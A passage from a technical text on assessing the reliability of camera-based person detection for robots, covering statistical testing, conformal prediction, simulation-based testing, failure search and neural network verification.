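Running day and night, a single robot would need about 342 years to complete the testing in the last row, and a hundred robots would need more than three. Developers would probably replace the detector several times in that period, restarting the count each time. A test plan that tolerates one miss needs even more testing, about 95 million encounters. The 150 hours for a supporting layer are easy to achieve. The laser scanner can protect people during the test, since testers only have to record whether the detector would have stopped the robot in time.

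*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) explains that the 95% means a worse system would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. The figure is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the system is good enough. The rule assumes that future encounters will resemble those in the test, so a change such as dimmer lamps can invalidate the result.

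### Why images are not independent trials

A 10-second encounter produces 100 images, but because misses come in runs, these are not 100 independent trials. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the total number of images, m is the number per encounter, and r is the correlation between misses in the same encounter. If r is 0, the misses are unrelated and each image counts as a separate test. If r is 1, the detector misses a person in all the images from an encounter or in none, so each encounter counts as a single test.

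With 10,000 images from 100 encounters and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 10,000 / 50.5, or about 198. If the detector missed nobody, a tester who counted images would claim at most one miss in about 3,300, but the corrected figure is one in 66. A camera ten times as fast would produce 100,000 images of the same encounters but raise the effective sample size only to 200.

The formula is an approximation here because it was made for estimating averages. It also needs a value for r, which testers can't estimate from a test without misses. They can avoid both problems by counting each encounter as a single trial.

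Encounters can be correlated too. If 30 workers take part in 100 encounters each, and the correlation between encounters with the same worker is 0.05, the 3,000 encounters count as about 504 independent ones. That is enough to support a claim of one miss in 170 instead of one in 1,000. Adding workers and sites would help more than adding hours with the same people. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) warn that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can lead, in the worst case, to dangerously optimistic claims.

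### Nine frames at Fraunhofer

A German project shows how much can depend on independence. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, describes a system that the research institute Fraunhofer IKS developed for a robot arm in a production hall. Workers walk around the arm and may carry things such as toolboxes, while automated vehicles deliver goods. The arm must stop for a person but may keep working beside a vehicle. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, the system divides the area into three zones, and the arm runs at full speed, slows down or stops depending on which zone a person is in.

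Three cameras on the ceiling record colour and depth from different angles, so one camera can see a person hidden from another. A learned detector looks for people and vehicles. As a fallback, conventional motion detection can find people the detector misses because of their pose or clothing, but not someone who keeps still.

The team tested the detector on 2,520 frames containing 7,532 marked instances of people. It missed 1,897 of these, a miss rate of 0.2518. The test set was deliberately difficult, with some people partly hidden or completely covered by clothing, so the miss rate might be lower in normal use.

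The team had set PL b as the requirement, which allows fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour. A miss rate of one in four is nowhere near that, so the team considered combining consecutive frames. The system would then fail only if it missed the person in all of them. For n frames, the calculation requires

0.2518ⁿ < 10⁻⁵.

Eight frames give 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is slightly too high, and nine give 4.1 × 10⁻⁶. Kurzidem and colleagues therefore conclude that nine frames meet the requirement, but only if the frames are statistically independent. They equate this condition with having no systematic errors.

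Their own results show that the condition doesn't hold. Directly after the calculation, they present two systematic errors, one of a person bending down to tie a shoe and one of a person mostly hidden behind a box. Someone tying a shoe stays in much the same pose from one frame to the next, so the ninth frame adds little information to the first. The team treats these errors as a reason for another round of development.

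A few such cases are enough to invalidate the calculation. Suppose the detector misses the person in every frame of 1% of encounters, and its misses are independent between frames in the rest. If the overall miss rate per frame is still 0.2518, the rate in the remaining encounters is 0.244, and the probability of missing someone throughout n frames is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.244ⁿ.

| Frames combined | All misses independent | 1% of encounters always missed |
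|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2518 | 0.2518 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| 9 | 0.0000041 | 0.010003 |
| 20 | 0.000000000001 | 0.01 |

The probability can't fall below 0.01 however many frames the system combines, and 0.01 is a thousand times the 10⁻⁵ in the calculation. To reach 10⁻⁵, developers would have to reduce the encounters that are always missed to fewer than one in 100,000. The test set is too small to show that. Even if all its frames were consecutive, 7,532 markings would make at most about 837 runs of nine. If the detector had found the person at least once in every run, and the runs were independent, the zero-failure rule would support a claim no better than one complete miss in 280 runs.

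The calculation also compares quantities with different units. The 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ is the probability of missing one person during one run of nine frames, whereas the PL b limit is a rate per hour. If people approached the arm 20 times an hour, as they do the warehouse robot, the rate would be 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, about eight times the limit. Meeting the limit would take eleven frames, if misses in different frames are still assumed to be independent.

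The eight additional frames would also take 0.8 seconds on the warehouse robot, adding about 2.5 metres to the separation distance and bringing it to about 7.8 metres. The robot could brake as soon as it detects a person in one frame, so it would usually react before the ninth. But the nine-frame figure holds only if the robot still has room to stop when the first detection comes in the ninth frame.

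### Do performance levels apply to recognition errors?

A more basic objection to the comparison with PL b is that the hourly rates in ISO 13849 describe random hardware faults, whereas a detector's misses are systematic. A builder can use a relay maker's reliability figure in any factory with similar loads and temperatures, but the same detector can have very different miss rates in two warehouses.

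Even a detector that always gives the same answer for the same image fails at unpredictable times, because nobody can predict the order in which workers arrive. Reliability engineers have long treated ordinary software this way, estimating its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails the next time it has to act. A missed detection can also injure a worker just as badly as a stuck relay can.

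The hourly limit is therefore a sensible target for how often people may be put in danger, but meeting it at one site doesn't show that a detector will meet it at another. Meeting the limit also isn't enough to earn the PL, because ISO 13849 separately requires measures against systematic faults. Kurzidem and colleagues similarly consider measured performance insufficient on its own, partly because there are too few test samples, and also want evidence about properties such as robustness to noise.

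### Starting from prior confidence

Bayesian inference takes into account what engineers knew about the detector before the test, which the zero-failure rule ignores. An assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. The outcome is a direct statement such as "the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% probability".

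A complete prior is hard to justify. An assessor may have grounds for saying "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than 10⁻³" (an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020), but not for saying how the probability is spread within that range. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the partial statement. It uses the prior that gives the lowest confidence after the test, out of all those consistent with the statement.

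Suppose an assessor is confident to degree a that the miss probability is at most ε, and wants to claim that it is at most b, a less demanding limit. The most pessimistic prior puts all of a exactly at ε and the rest just above b. After n encounters without a miss, the confidence in the claim is

a(1 − ε)ⁿ / [a(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ].

This is the failure-free case of the theorems that Salako and Muhammad (2026) prove in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. For the warehouse robot, b is 5 × 10⁻⁸. If the developers aimed for a rate ten times lower, the encounters needed for 95% confidence are:

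| Prior confidence that the detector meets the stricter aim | Encounters without a miss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 65 million |
| 80% | 35 million |
| 90% | 17 million |
| 95% | none |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that high prior confidence could reduce the testing to a feasible amount. In the last row, an assessor who is already 95% confident needs no test. The argument then depends entirely on the prior, and 95% confidence in a rate of one miss in 200 million encounters would be extremely hard to justify for a person detector.

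Even for a supporting layer, the assessor needs evidence for the prior. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the detector misses at most 1 person in 10,000 needs only about 830 encounters without a miss, instead of 3,000, to claim that it misses at most 1 in 1,000. But justifying that prior by testing alone would take about 23,000 earlier encounters without a miss. The assessor would have to rely on other evidence, such as the quality of the development process and experience with comparable detectors. Salako and Muhammad recommend formal methods for turning such expert judgments into probabilities, and checking whether the result changes much when the prior does.

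They also examine how a failure changes the assessor's confidence. Their example is a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which can fail by intervening needlessly (a false alarm) or by not intervening when it should (a miss). If the log records only that a failure occurred, confidence falls but recovers after enough further decisions without another. If the log shows that the failure was a miss, confidence can fall to zero and never recover. This happens when the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor fails only through false alarms, in which case a single miss would show that this monitor isn't good.

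Confidence can recover after a failure if the assessor has evidence that even a good monitor must sometimes produce both misses and false alarms. In one scenario, a monitor fails after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. The assessor then needs about 10¹³ more without a failure, roughly a thousand times as many as when the log omits the type of failure. Omitting the type therefore gives a more optimistic result, even though both calculations are meant to be conservative. A robot builder should record whether each failure was a miss or a false alarm.

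Salako and Muhammad modelled decisions whose outcome can depend on the previous one, with an assessor who is not certain that they are independent. As the failure-free record grew, the assessor's confidence first rose and then fell, eventually towards zero. A very long clean record can also mean that easy conditions have persisted. For example, a warehouse robot might work for six months without a miss because nobody knelt in its aisles.

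The basic method assumes that the detector and the conditions that produce encounters stay the same. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the periods between significant software updates or changes in the environment. Other versions can use evidence from an older detector, but the assessor then has to justify believing that the new one is at least as good. That is difficult when an update can introduce new misses while reducing the total number.

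### Dividing the input space into cells

Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, present a model that estimates the probability that a classifier gets the next input wrong. To get more information from each test image, the model combines how often each kind of input occurs (the operational profile) with how easily small changes to an input make the classifier fail.

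The method has four steps:

1. Divide all possible inputs into small cells, each small enough that every input in it has the same correct label.
2. Estimate the probability Opᵢ that the next input falls into cell i, using data that represent actual use.
3. Estimate the probability λᵢ that the classifier is wrong for a random input from that cell, by testing many slightly altered inputs.
4. Add up the results as λ = Σ Opᵢλᵢ.

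The sum works like the previous section's reweighting of miss rates for bright and dim light, but with many more and much smaller categories. A cell in which the classifier often fails adds little to the sum if the robot almost never meets inputs from that cell.

Dong and colleagues first applied the method to artificial data made up of points in a square, each belonging to one of two classes. They used 62,500 cells. The classifier's failure probability was 0.30% when all cells counted equally and 0.49% when they were weighted by the operational profile. The weighted figure was higher because points occurred most often near the border between the classes, where the classifier made most of its errors.

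However, the same classifier got 1.8% of the ordinary test points wrong. If those points follow the operational profile, as the method assumes of its data, their error rate is a direct estimate of the same probability, and it is almost four times as high. Dong and colleagues take the low figures as a sign that the classifier is robust. Another possible reason is that the method labels cells with no data by a majority vote among the classifier's own predictions, so a cell in which the classifier is consistently wrong counts as almost entirely correct. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the classifier performs very badly in some regions.

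Images have too many possible cells to test them all, so the researchers compress each image into a few numbers, estimate the operational profile from those numbers, and test only a random sample of cells around images they already have. They test each cell by slightly altering the image's pixels. The cell around an image of a standing worker therefore contains noisier versions of that image but no image of the worker kneeling, so testing within cells can't make up for missing data.

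The team tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipes. The vehicle had to recognise six objects, including an oil barrel and its own docking cage. The researchers traced possible collisions to recognition errors but had no numerical target for the vehicle's safety. They suggested basing one on the record of human divers and remote operators, but noted that such data are scarce.

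The study compared two versions of the detector, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the model. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability, but it also lowered average precision on test images from 0.92 to 0.85, and for the docking cage from 0.91 to 0.71.

In a second study, a real wheeled robot had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training reduced the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and from 0.99 to 0.52 for the one-way sign. Dong and colleagues conclude that a detector can lose more in ordinary accuracy than it gains in robustness, making it less reliable overall. A builder who looked only at robustness would have missed this, so combining robustness with the operational profile is useful for comparing detectors.

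The method is weaker as a basis for a safety claim. Its estimates agreed with those from 100,000 random samples in one check on a medical decision tool with 11 inputs, but neither robot study compares them with failures counted in operation. The model also covers only whether the detector names an object correctly, and does not yet cover position, timing or tracking. It counts only the image in which an object first appears, to keep inputs independent.

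The estimate applies to future use only if the operational profile stays the same or the builder updates it. Updating the profile requires new images, but they don't have to be labelled. If some of the images are of a new kind, the builder also needs to run new tests in the cells they fall into.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. Instead of estimating how often a detector is wrong, it calculates how large a safety margin its output needs. The builder runs the detector on N calibration cases with known answers and gives each case a score that measures the error, such as the distance between a person's true and reported positions. The builder then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and chooses a threshold:

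q = the score at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where ε is the acceptable failure probability and the brackets mean rounding up. The score of a new case is at most q with probability at least 1 − ε.

For example, a builder might measure the position error in 99 encounters with the warehouse robot. For a failure probability of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.15 metres, the robot can allow for 0.15 metres in every encounter, and the true error will be within this margin at least 95% of the time.

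The guarantee holds for any detector and any error distribution, provided the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of their scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and in at least 95 of them it is no larger than the threshold.

Dixit, Mei and colleagues used the method in *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) to keep a four-legged robot from walking into chairs. The robot's pretrained detector drew 3D boxes around the chairs. For calibration, the researchers simulated 400 rooms with one to five chairs each. The score for each room was how much the boxes had to be enlarged to cover every visible chair completely.

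Because the system runs in a closed loop, larger boxes change the robot's path, and it may then see the chairs from angles that the calibration did not include. The researchers therefore calculated the score from 2,000 positions in each room and used the worst score, so the guarantee holds for any path the planner chooses among those positions.

The researchers aimed for safety in 85% of new rooms, which required enlarging the boxes by 0.73 metres. To avoid blocking every path, the robot treated only the space shared by its successive boxes as occupied. In 30 real layouts, with chairs the detector had not seen before, the robot was safe in 90% of trials. For comparison, the researchers calibrated the boxes to the average error across positions instead of the worst case. This enlarged the boxes by only 0.02 metres, and the robot hit a chair in half of the trials.

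The comparison strongly supports using the worst case, but 30 trials are too few to confirm the 85%. With three failures in 30, the true failure rate could be as high as 24% at 95% confidence. The calibration rooms were also simulated and had one to five chairs, while the real ones had four to eight, so the rooms were not strictly exchangeable. The method still performed well, but its mathematical guarantee doesn't cover this difference.

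For the warehouse robot, conformal prediction works best for setting the margin for position errors. It can't correct for a person the detector misses completely, such as a worker kneeling alone in an aisle, because there is no box to enlarge. The method also needs a lot of data to support very low failure rates. For a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁸, the formula gives a finite threshold only with at least 19,999,999 calibration encounters.

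The experiment covered only stationary obstacles. People can also break exchangeability by adapting to the robot. Workers who have learned that it always stops may cross closer in front of it than they did when the builder collected the calibration data. The old encounters would then no longer be exchangeable with the new ones, even if the warehouse, lamps and detector had stayed the same.

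## Testing in simulation and searching for failures

A single warehouse robot would need about 342 years to have 60 million encounters. Simulated encounters of 10 seconds each would add up to 19 years of driving, which 1,000 computers could run in a week. But the resulting miss rate would apply to the real warehouse only if the detector made the same mistakes there as in simulation.

Simulation also lets testers stage scenes that are too dangerous to try with people, such as a worker stepping out 2 metres in front of the robot. The simulator stores the exact position of every worker, so the test does not rely on human labellers, who could overlook the same worker the detector missed. Unlike a test on recorded images, a simulated test also runs in a closed loop, in which the robot's actions change what its camera sees next.

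Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, surveyed 235 studies of how simulated driving differs from real driving. They warn that a simulator that is easier than reality hides failures and creates false confidence, while a flawed simulator wastes engineers' time on failures that never happen on the road. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot for grasping space debris. It appeared to meet its requirements in simulation until tests on a physical testbed exposed the limits of the hardware.

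### How simulators make images

Most simulators work like video games. They hold 3D models of the floor, racks and people, and calculate what a virtual camera would see. CARLA, a driving simulator, was the most common in Lambertenghi and colleagues' survey, used in 45 studies. Testers can place anything anywhere, but the images are often too clean. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies that test self-driving systems, said that simulated sensor behaviour, materials and reflections differ from real ones. They thought a simulator good enough for testing planning might not be suitable for testing perception. In a warehouse, the missing details might be glare on plastic wrap or image noise in a dim aisle, which can cause missed detections.

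Developers can narrow this gap by measuring a real sensor's faults and reproducing them in simulation. *VisionSIM* (2026) describes a simulated copy of a commercial lidar. Modelling effects such as glare reduced the error in its simulated distances by about 1.5 metres.

A second approach reconstructs a site from real recordings and then renders new views of it, so the scene includes the actual warehouse's clutter and worn surfaces. But when the simulated robot leaves the recorded path, the software has to fill in surfaces the camera never saw. The recorded light and shadows also tend to stay in the scene, so a reconstruction from noon is a poor test of low evening sun. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) pairs real driving images with reconstructed ones, finds a visual gap even when the geometry matches, and uses a generative model to reduce it.

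Learned video models, often called world models, need no 3D models. A network takes the current image and the robot's next movement, and predicts the images that follow. Because it doesn't store a fixed scene, objects can appear or vanish. Small errors build up as each predicted image becomes the input for the next. The tester also loses the exact ground truth, because the video comes without a record of where the worker stands. If the worker fades out of the video and the robot drives on, the vision system appears to have missed the worker, even though the simulator caused the failure.

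### Comparing errors instead of appearances

A simulated image can look real to people and still be much easier for a detector than a photograph. Testers should therefore stage the same scenes in reality and in simulation, run the same detector on both, and compare its errors scene by scene. In Lambertenghi and colleagues' survey, 132 studies made some kind of matched comparison between simulation and reality, and 24 compared image features or quality.

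Overall error rates are not enough. Suppose the warehouse team stages 200 encounters both ways:

| | Missed in simulation | Found in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in reality | 1 | 9 |
| Found in reality | 9 | 181 |

The detector misses 5% of encounters both in simulation and in reality, but only one encounter is a miss in both. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 0.5 encounters. The simulator gives the right miss rate but doesn't show which workers are in danger, and its rate could be badly wrong under a different mix of conditions.

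Chen and Negrut (2024), in *Instance Performance Difference*, quantified this comparison. They paired rocks in photographs of a mock lunar landscape with the same rocks in simulated images. For each rock, they measured how well the detector's box overlapped the true one in each image, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match, then averaged the differences across the pairs. With a detector trained on real photographs, the average difference was 0.32 for images made with a reflection model developed for planetary surfaces and 0.23 for images made with a general-purpose model. The specialised model was therefore the worse choice for this detector, though even 0.23 is a large difference on this scale.

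Matched trials can also correct a simulator's bias. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, estimate how well a robot arm's policy, the learned model that controls its movements, performs in reality:

estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the matched trials.

Suppose a policy scores 90% over thousands of simulated runs. It scores 80% in a set of real trials and 88% in simulated versions of those same trials. The simulator overstates the score by 8 percentage points on the matched trials, so the estimate of real-world performance is 90 − 8 = 82%.

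The method was tested on a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items and similar objects. For one policy, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects to 60 matched trials narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Narrowing it that much with real trials alone would have required over a quarter more real trials. For a second policy, π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving in real trials was about a fifth.

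The researchers then left out the hardest of π0's four starting positions. The correlation fell to −0.05 and simulation saved nothing, even though the robot, policy and simulator had not changed. A simulator can therefore help distinguish easy positions from hard ones but be useless for distinguishing among the easy ones, so testers have to validate it for each question they use it to answer.

The uncertainty in the correction comes from the real trials, so running more simulations doesn't remove it. A few hundred matched encounters can't show that a simulated miss rate is accurate to within the warehouse robot's limit of 5 × 10⁻⁸.

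### Robot policies in a learned video simulator

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) compared a learned simulator with more than 1,600 real trials. The team at Google DeepMind adapted the video model Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would see. Eight versions of a policy attempted 80 combinations of scene and instruction in eight-second episodes, and people judged whether each attempt succeeded.

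The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, but its success rates were lower than the real ones. The team also used an image editor to change the scenes, then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra objects on the table would matter least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86. The team reports that small objects remain difficult to simulate and that objects sometimes appear from nowhere in the simulation.

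A later system matched real rankings even more closely. Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, started simulated runs from the first images of real trials and had another AI model score the 4,186 resulting videos. Across eight policies, the correlation with the real leaderboard was 0.989. The correlation compares each policy's overall score, so it doesn't show that the simulator predicted the outcome of individual trials.

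Simulators can also err in the unsafe direction by overrating a policy. Veo's success rates were too low, but *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly higher scores in its simulator than in real trials on four tasks. *GroundedDream* (2026) explains that a model trained mainly on successful demonstrations can still predict success too often when a policy strays from them, and found that two such simulators overrated weak policies the most.

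The more serious problem for safety is that these models can misrepresent failure. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them, mostly against conventional simulators. It looked for small changes in a scene, such as moving a basket, that made a policy start to fail. In one set of tasks, 95.2% of the models' responses understated the change in the success rate. The models' estimates of how often policies failed through bad planning or clumsy execution were also off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average.

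Learned simulators are already useful for choosing which version of a policy to try on a real robot. But they are poor evidence of where a policy stops being safe, because they tend not to show exactly where it starts to fail.

### Searching for dangerous scenes

Random simulated encounters mostly repeat easy cases. Falsification instead searches for a scene in which the robot breaks a safety rule:

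1. The tester describes a scene with parameters, such as the worker's posture and position, the light and the height of a pallet.
2. The simulator runs the scene and calculates a score for how close the robot came to harm, for example its smallest distance from the worker.
3. An optimiser uses the scores so far to choose the next scene.
4. The search continues until the robot hits someone or the computing time runs out.

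A search with the warehouse robot and a worker who stays still might go like this:

| Scene | Distance at which the robot reacts to the worker | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Standing, bright light | 5.3 m | 3.4 m |
| Kneeling, bright light | 4.0 m | 2.1 m |
| Kneeling, dim light | 2.5 m | 0.6 m |
| Kneeling behind a pallet, dim light | 1.5 m | 0, collision at about 0.9 m/s |

If the simulator reported only "safe" or "collision", the first three scenes would get the same result, and the optimiser would have no basis for favouring dim light. The distance provides that basis, but it can also mislead the search. A worker crouching behind a closed rack door may never come close to the robot, so the score would not lead the optimiser to try opening the door.

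Scenic is a programming language for describing such scenes, and VerifAI is an open-source toolkit that searches them. A Scenic program describes a distribution of scenes. For the warehouse, it might place a worker 2 to 8 metres ahead, kneeling in 5% of cases, under light that varies between two limits. VerifAI draws scenes from the program, runs them in a simulator such as CARLA and checks them against a formal safety rule.

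Rendering images and running a large network for every scene is slow. Mitra and colleagues describe a faster method that first replaces the network with a simple function and finds situations in which a wrong output from that function would turn a safe outcome into an unsafe one. It then searches only those situations for images that the real network gets wrong. In the warehouse, it would ignore misses at 10 metres and concentrate on workers close enough for a miss to matter. The method has found failures in driving systems whose networks have hundreds of millions of parameters. VerifAI can also split a long scenario into shorter ones and run them in parallel, which helps when a single simulation takes hours or days.

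Engineers have used the two tools on an aircraft taxiing system and on a full-size self-driving car, both in simulation and on the road. Repeating a simulated failure with real equipment is important because it shows whether the fault is in the robot or the simulator. The Gemini team also reproduced two simulated failures with real props. In one, the robot touched a person's hand after being told to grab a red block quickly. In the other, it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors.

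### Working backwards from the failure

In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) start from the unsafe outcome. Their main example is a simulated Cessna that taxis along a runway at 5 m/s. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a camera on the right wing, and a controller steers towards the centreline. A state is unsafe if the aircraft is at least 10 metres from the centreline.

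The researchers divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into a grid of about a million states. At each one, they rendered the camera image in a flight simulator and recorded the steering command. They could then work backwards to find which starting states would eventually take the aircraft off the runway, and inspect the images from those states.

The resulting map of dangerous starting states helped the researchers find specific causes. In the morning, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft off. When the researchers covered the marking with a patch in the colour of the runway, the aircraft taxied safely. It was also safe from the same starting point at night, because the marking was too dark to see. From other starting points, the aircraft left the runway only at night, because darkness hid the centreline. A test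 that compared only average errors by day and by night could have missed both effects.

Random search needed 145 runs on average to find the side-marking failure once. The full analysis took about 6.5 hours, because it reuses each image for every path that passes through that image's state. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a separate path from every state would take 67.5 days. That is enough time for about a million runs of six seconds each, but they give a figure of roughly 100,000 runs, which would take only about a week.

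The researchers also examined an indoor robot that uses a camera to steer around furniture. It headed for gaps that were too narrow and, in one hallway, drove into a wall. When they changed the wall's colour in the image, the robot's network steered correctly.

The method would be difficult to apply to the warehouse robot. The indoor robot needed a grid of about 24 million states, and adding a worker's position at the same resolution would raise the number to about 63 billion. The calculation also requires the current state to determine the robot's command. A tracker stores information from earlier images, so that information would have to be part of the state.

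### From finding failures to estimating their frequency

The share of runs that fail in a directed search doesn't measure how often the system would fail in use. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck as another vehicle cut in front of it. They added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. With random errors, 2,000 runs produced no collisions. They then trained two search programs, on 1,000 runs each, to choose harmful errors. In 300 further runs, one program caused collisions 94.6% of the time and the other 3.1%.

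The first program mostly repeated one pattern, using errors that were much less likely under the assumed error model. The second found fewer collisions, but they were more varied and more likely. Braking could no longer have prevented four of its nine collisions, and the researchers attributed the other five to the planner. Because they altered positions instead of images, the results show which perception errors the truck can't tolerate, but not whether its sensors make them.

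Importance sampling turns failures from a biased test into an estimate of their real frequency. The tester draws dangerous scenes more often than they occur, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. As *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) sets out, the test can draw from any distribution that includes all the scenes in which the system fails. The estimate is

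failure rate = (1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all failed runs,

where N is the number of runs, p(x) is how often scene x occurs in use, and q(x) is how often the test draws it.

Suppose a worker kneels in dim light in one of every 1,000 warehouse encounters. The testers simulate 2,000 encounters and make half of them this kind:

| Scene | Share in use | Share in test | Weight of a failure | Runs | Failures |
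|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling in dim light | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 1,000 | 10 |
| All others | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 1,000 | 0 |

The estimate is 10 × 0.002 / 2,000, or one failure in 100,000 encounters. Random testing would need about a million encounters to produce ten such failures.

The saving applies only to failures the testers knew to look for. A single failure among the other scenes would have a weight of 1.998 and raise the estimate about a hundredfold, to one in 1,000. The 1,000 clean runs don't rule out such failures, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that the method can fail when the test distribution doesn't cover the real one well. The weights also depend on the assumed mix of encounters. If workers kneel in dim light twice as often as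 assumed, the true failure rate from this cause is twice the estimate.

Deliberate attacks have no such frequency. An attacker can interfere with a camera physically, for example by blocking its view, shining light into it or placing misleading patterns in front of it. A low average miss rate offers little protection, because the attacker can choose the conditions in which the detector does worst. Designers therefore have to ask whether the robot would still be safe if the camera failed at the worst possible moment. A robot with an independent laser scanner could still stop, unless the attacker had interfered with the scanner too.

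## What can be proved mathematically

A test checks a detector only on the images testers chose, whereas a proof can cover a whole range of images, including ones nobody has recorded. Existing tools can produce such proofs for a single network, but only for slight changes to an image. To produce them for a complete robot, the tools need to replace the camera or the vision component with a simpler model.

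### Local robustness

The most common claim about a single network is local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular image don't change the network's answer. Let f be the network, x⁰ the image and ε the largest change allowed in any of its numbers. The network is locally robust at x⁰ if

f(x) = f(x⁰) for every image x with |xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ| ≤ ε for all i.

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, ε = 1/255 allows each brightness value to move up or down by one of the camera's 256 levels.

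Take an image of just two pixels with brightness 0.6 and 0.4, and let each vary by 0.2. Then x₁ lies in [0.4, 0.8] and x₂ in [0.2, 0.6]. The network calculates

output = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is therefore the difference in brightness between the two pixels. Suppose the network reports an edge if the output is above 0.7. For the original image the output is 0.2, so the network reports no edge. The claim to prove is that it reports no edge anywhere in the range.

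The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest values each step can produce. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.6, so the first ReLU gives at most 0.6. The difference x₂ − x₁ lies between −0.6 and 0.2, so the second gives at most 0.2. Together they give at most 0.8, which is above 0.7, so the proof fails.

The claim is still true. The bound of 0.8 assumes that both ReLUs reach their maximum at once, which is impossible because one needs x₁ to be the larger number and the other needs x₂ to be. Splitting the problem by the sign of x₁ − x₂ removes the error:

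| Case | First ReLU | Second ReLU | Output at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≥ x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | 0 | 0.6 |
| x₁ < x₂ | 0 | x₂ − x₁ | 0.2 |

The output is at most 0.6 in either case, which proves the claim for all the images in the range.

### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

Passing limits through a network layer by layer, as in the failed attempt, is called bound propagation. Modern tools use sloping lines as limits instead of fixed numbers. Write z for x₁ − x₂, which lies between −0.2 and 0.6. Over that range, ReLU(z) never exceeds 0.75z + 0.15, and ReLU(−z) never exceeds 0.15 − 0.25z. The output is therefore at most 0.5z + 0.3, which reaches 0.6 when z is 0.6. The lines give the true maximum without splitting because they account for both ReLUs depending on the same z.

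In a large network, the gaps between the lines and the true curves add up over many layers, and the final bound may again be too loose to prove the claim. The tool then uses branch-and-bound. It splits the problem, either by dividing the range of inputs or by choosing a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative and treating the two cases separately. It calculates new bounds for each part and splits again wherever they are still too loose. The tool proves the claim by showing that it holds in every part, and refutes it by finding a single image that violates it.

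Branch-and-bound can have too many cases to check. Thirty undecided ReLUs can produce more than a billion combinations of signs. Good bounds settle many combinations at once, but a tool can still run out of time. The claim then remains undecided, because failing to prove that a network is safe doesn't show that it is unsafe.

### What current tools can handle

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest one, which had 13 tools and 3,618 problems. Each problem consisted of a network, a claim about it and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150 points.

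The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines sloping bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. The runner-up, Vibecheck, uses similar methods. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

The vision networks in the competition vary widely in size:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, image classification | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 |
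| TinyImageNet, image classification | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 |
| CIFAR-100, image classification | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 6 |

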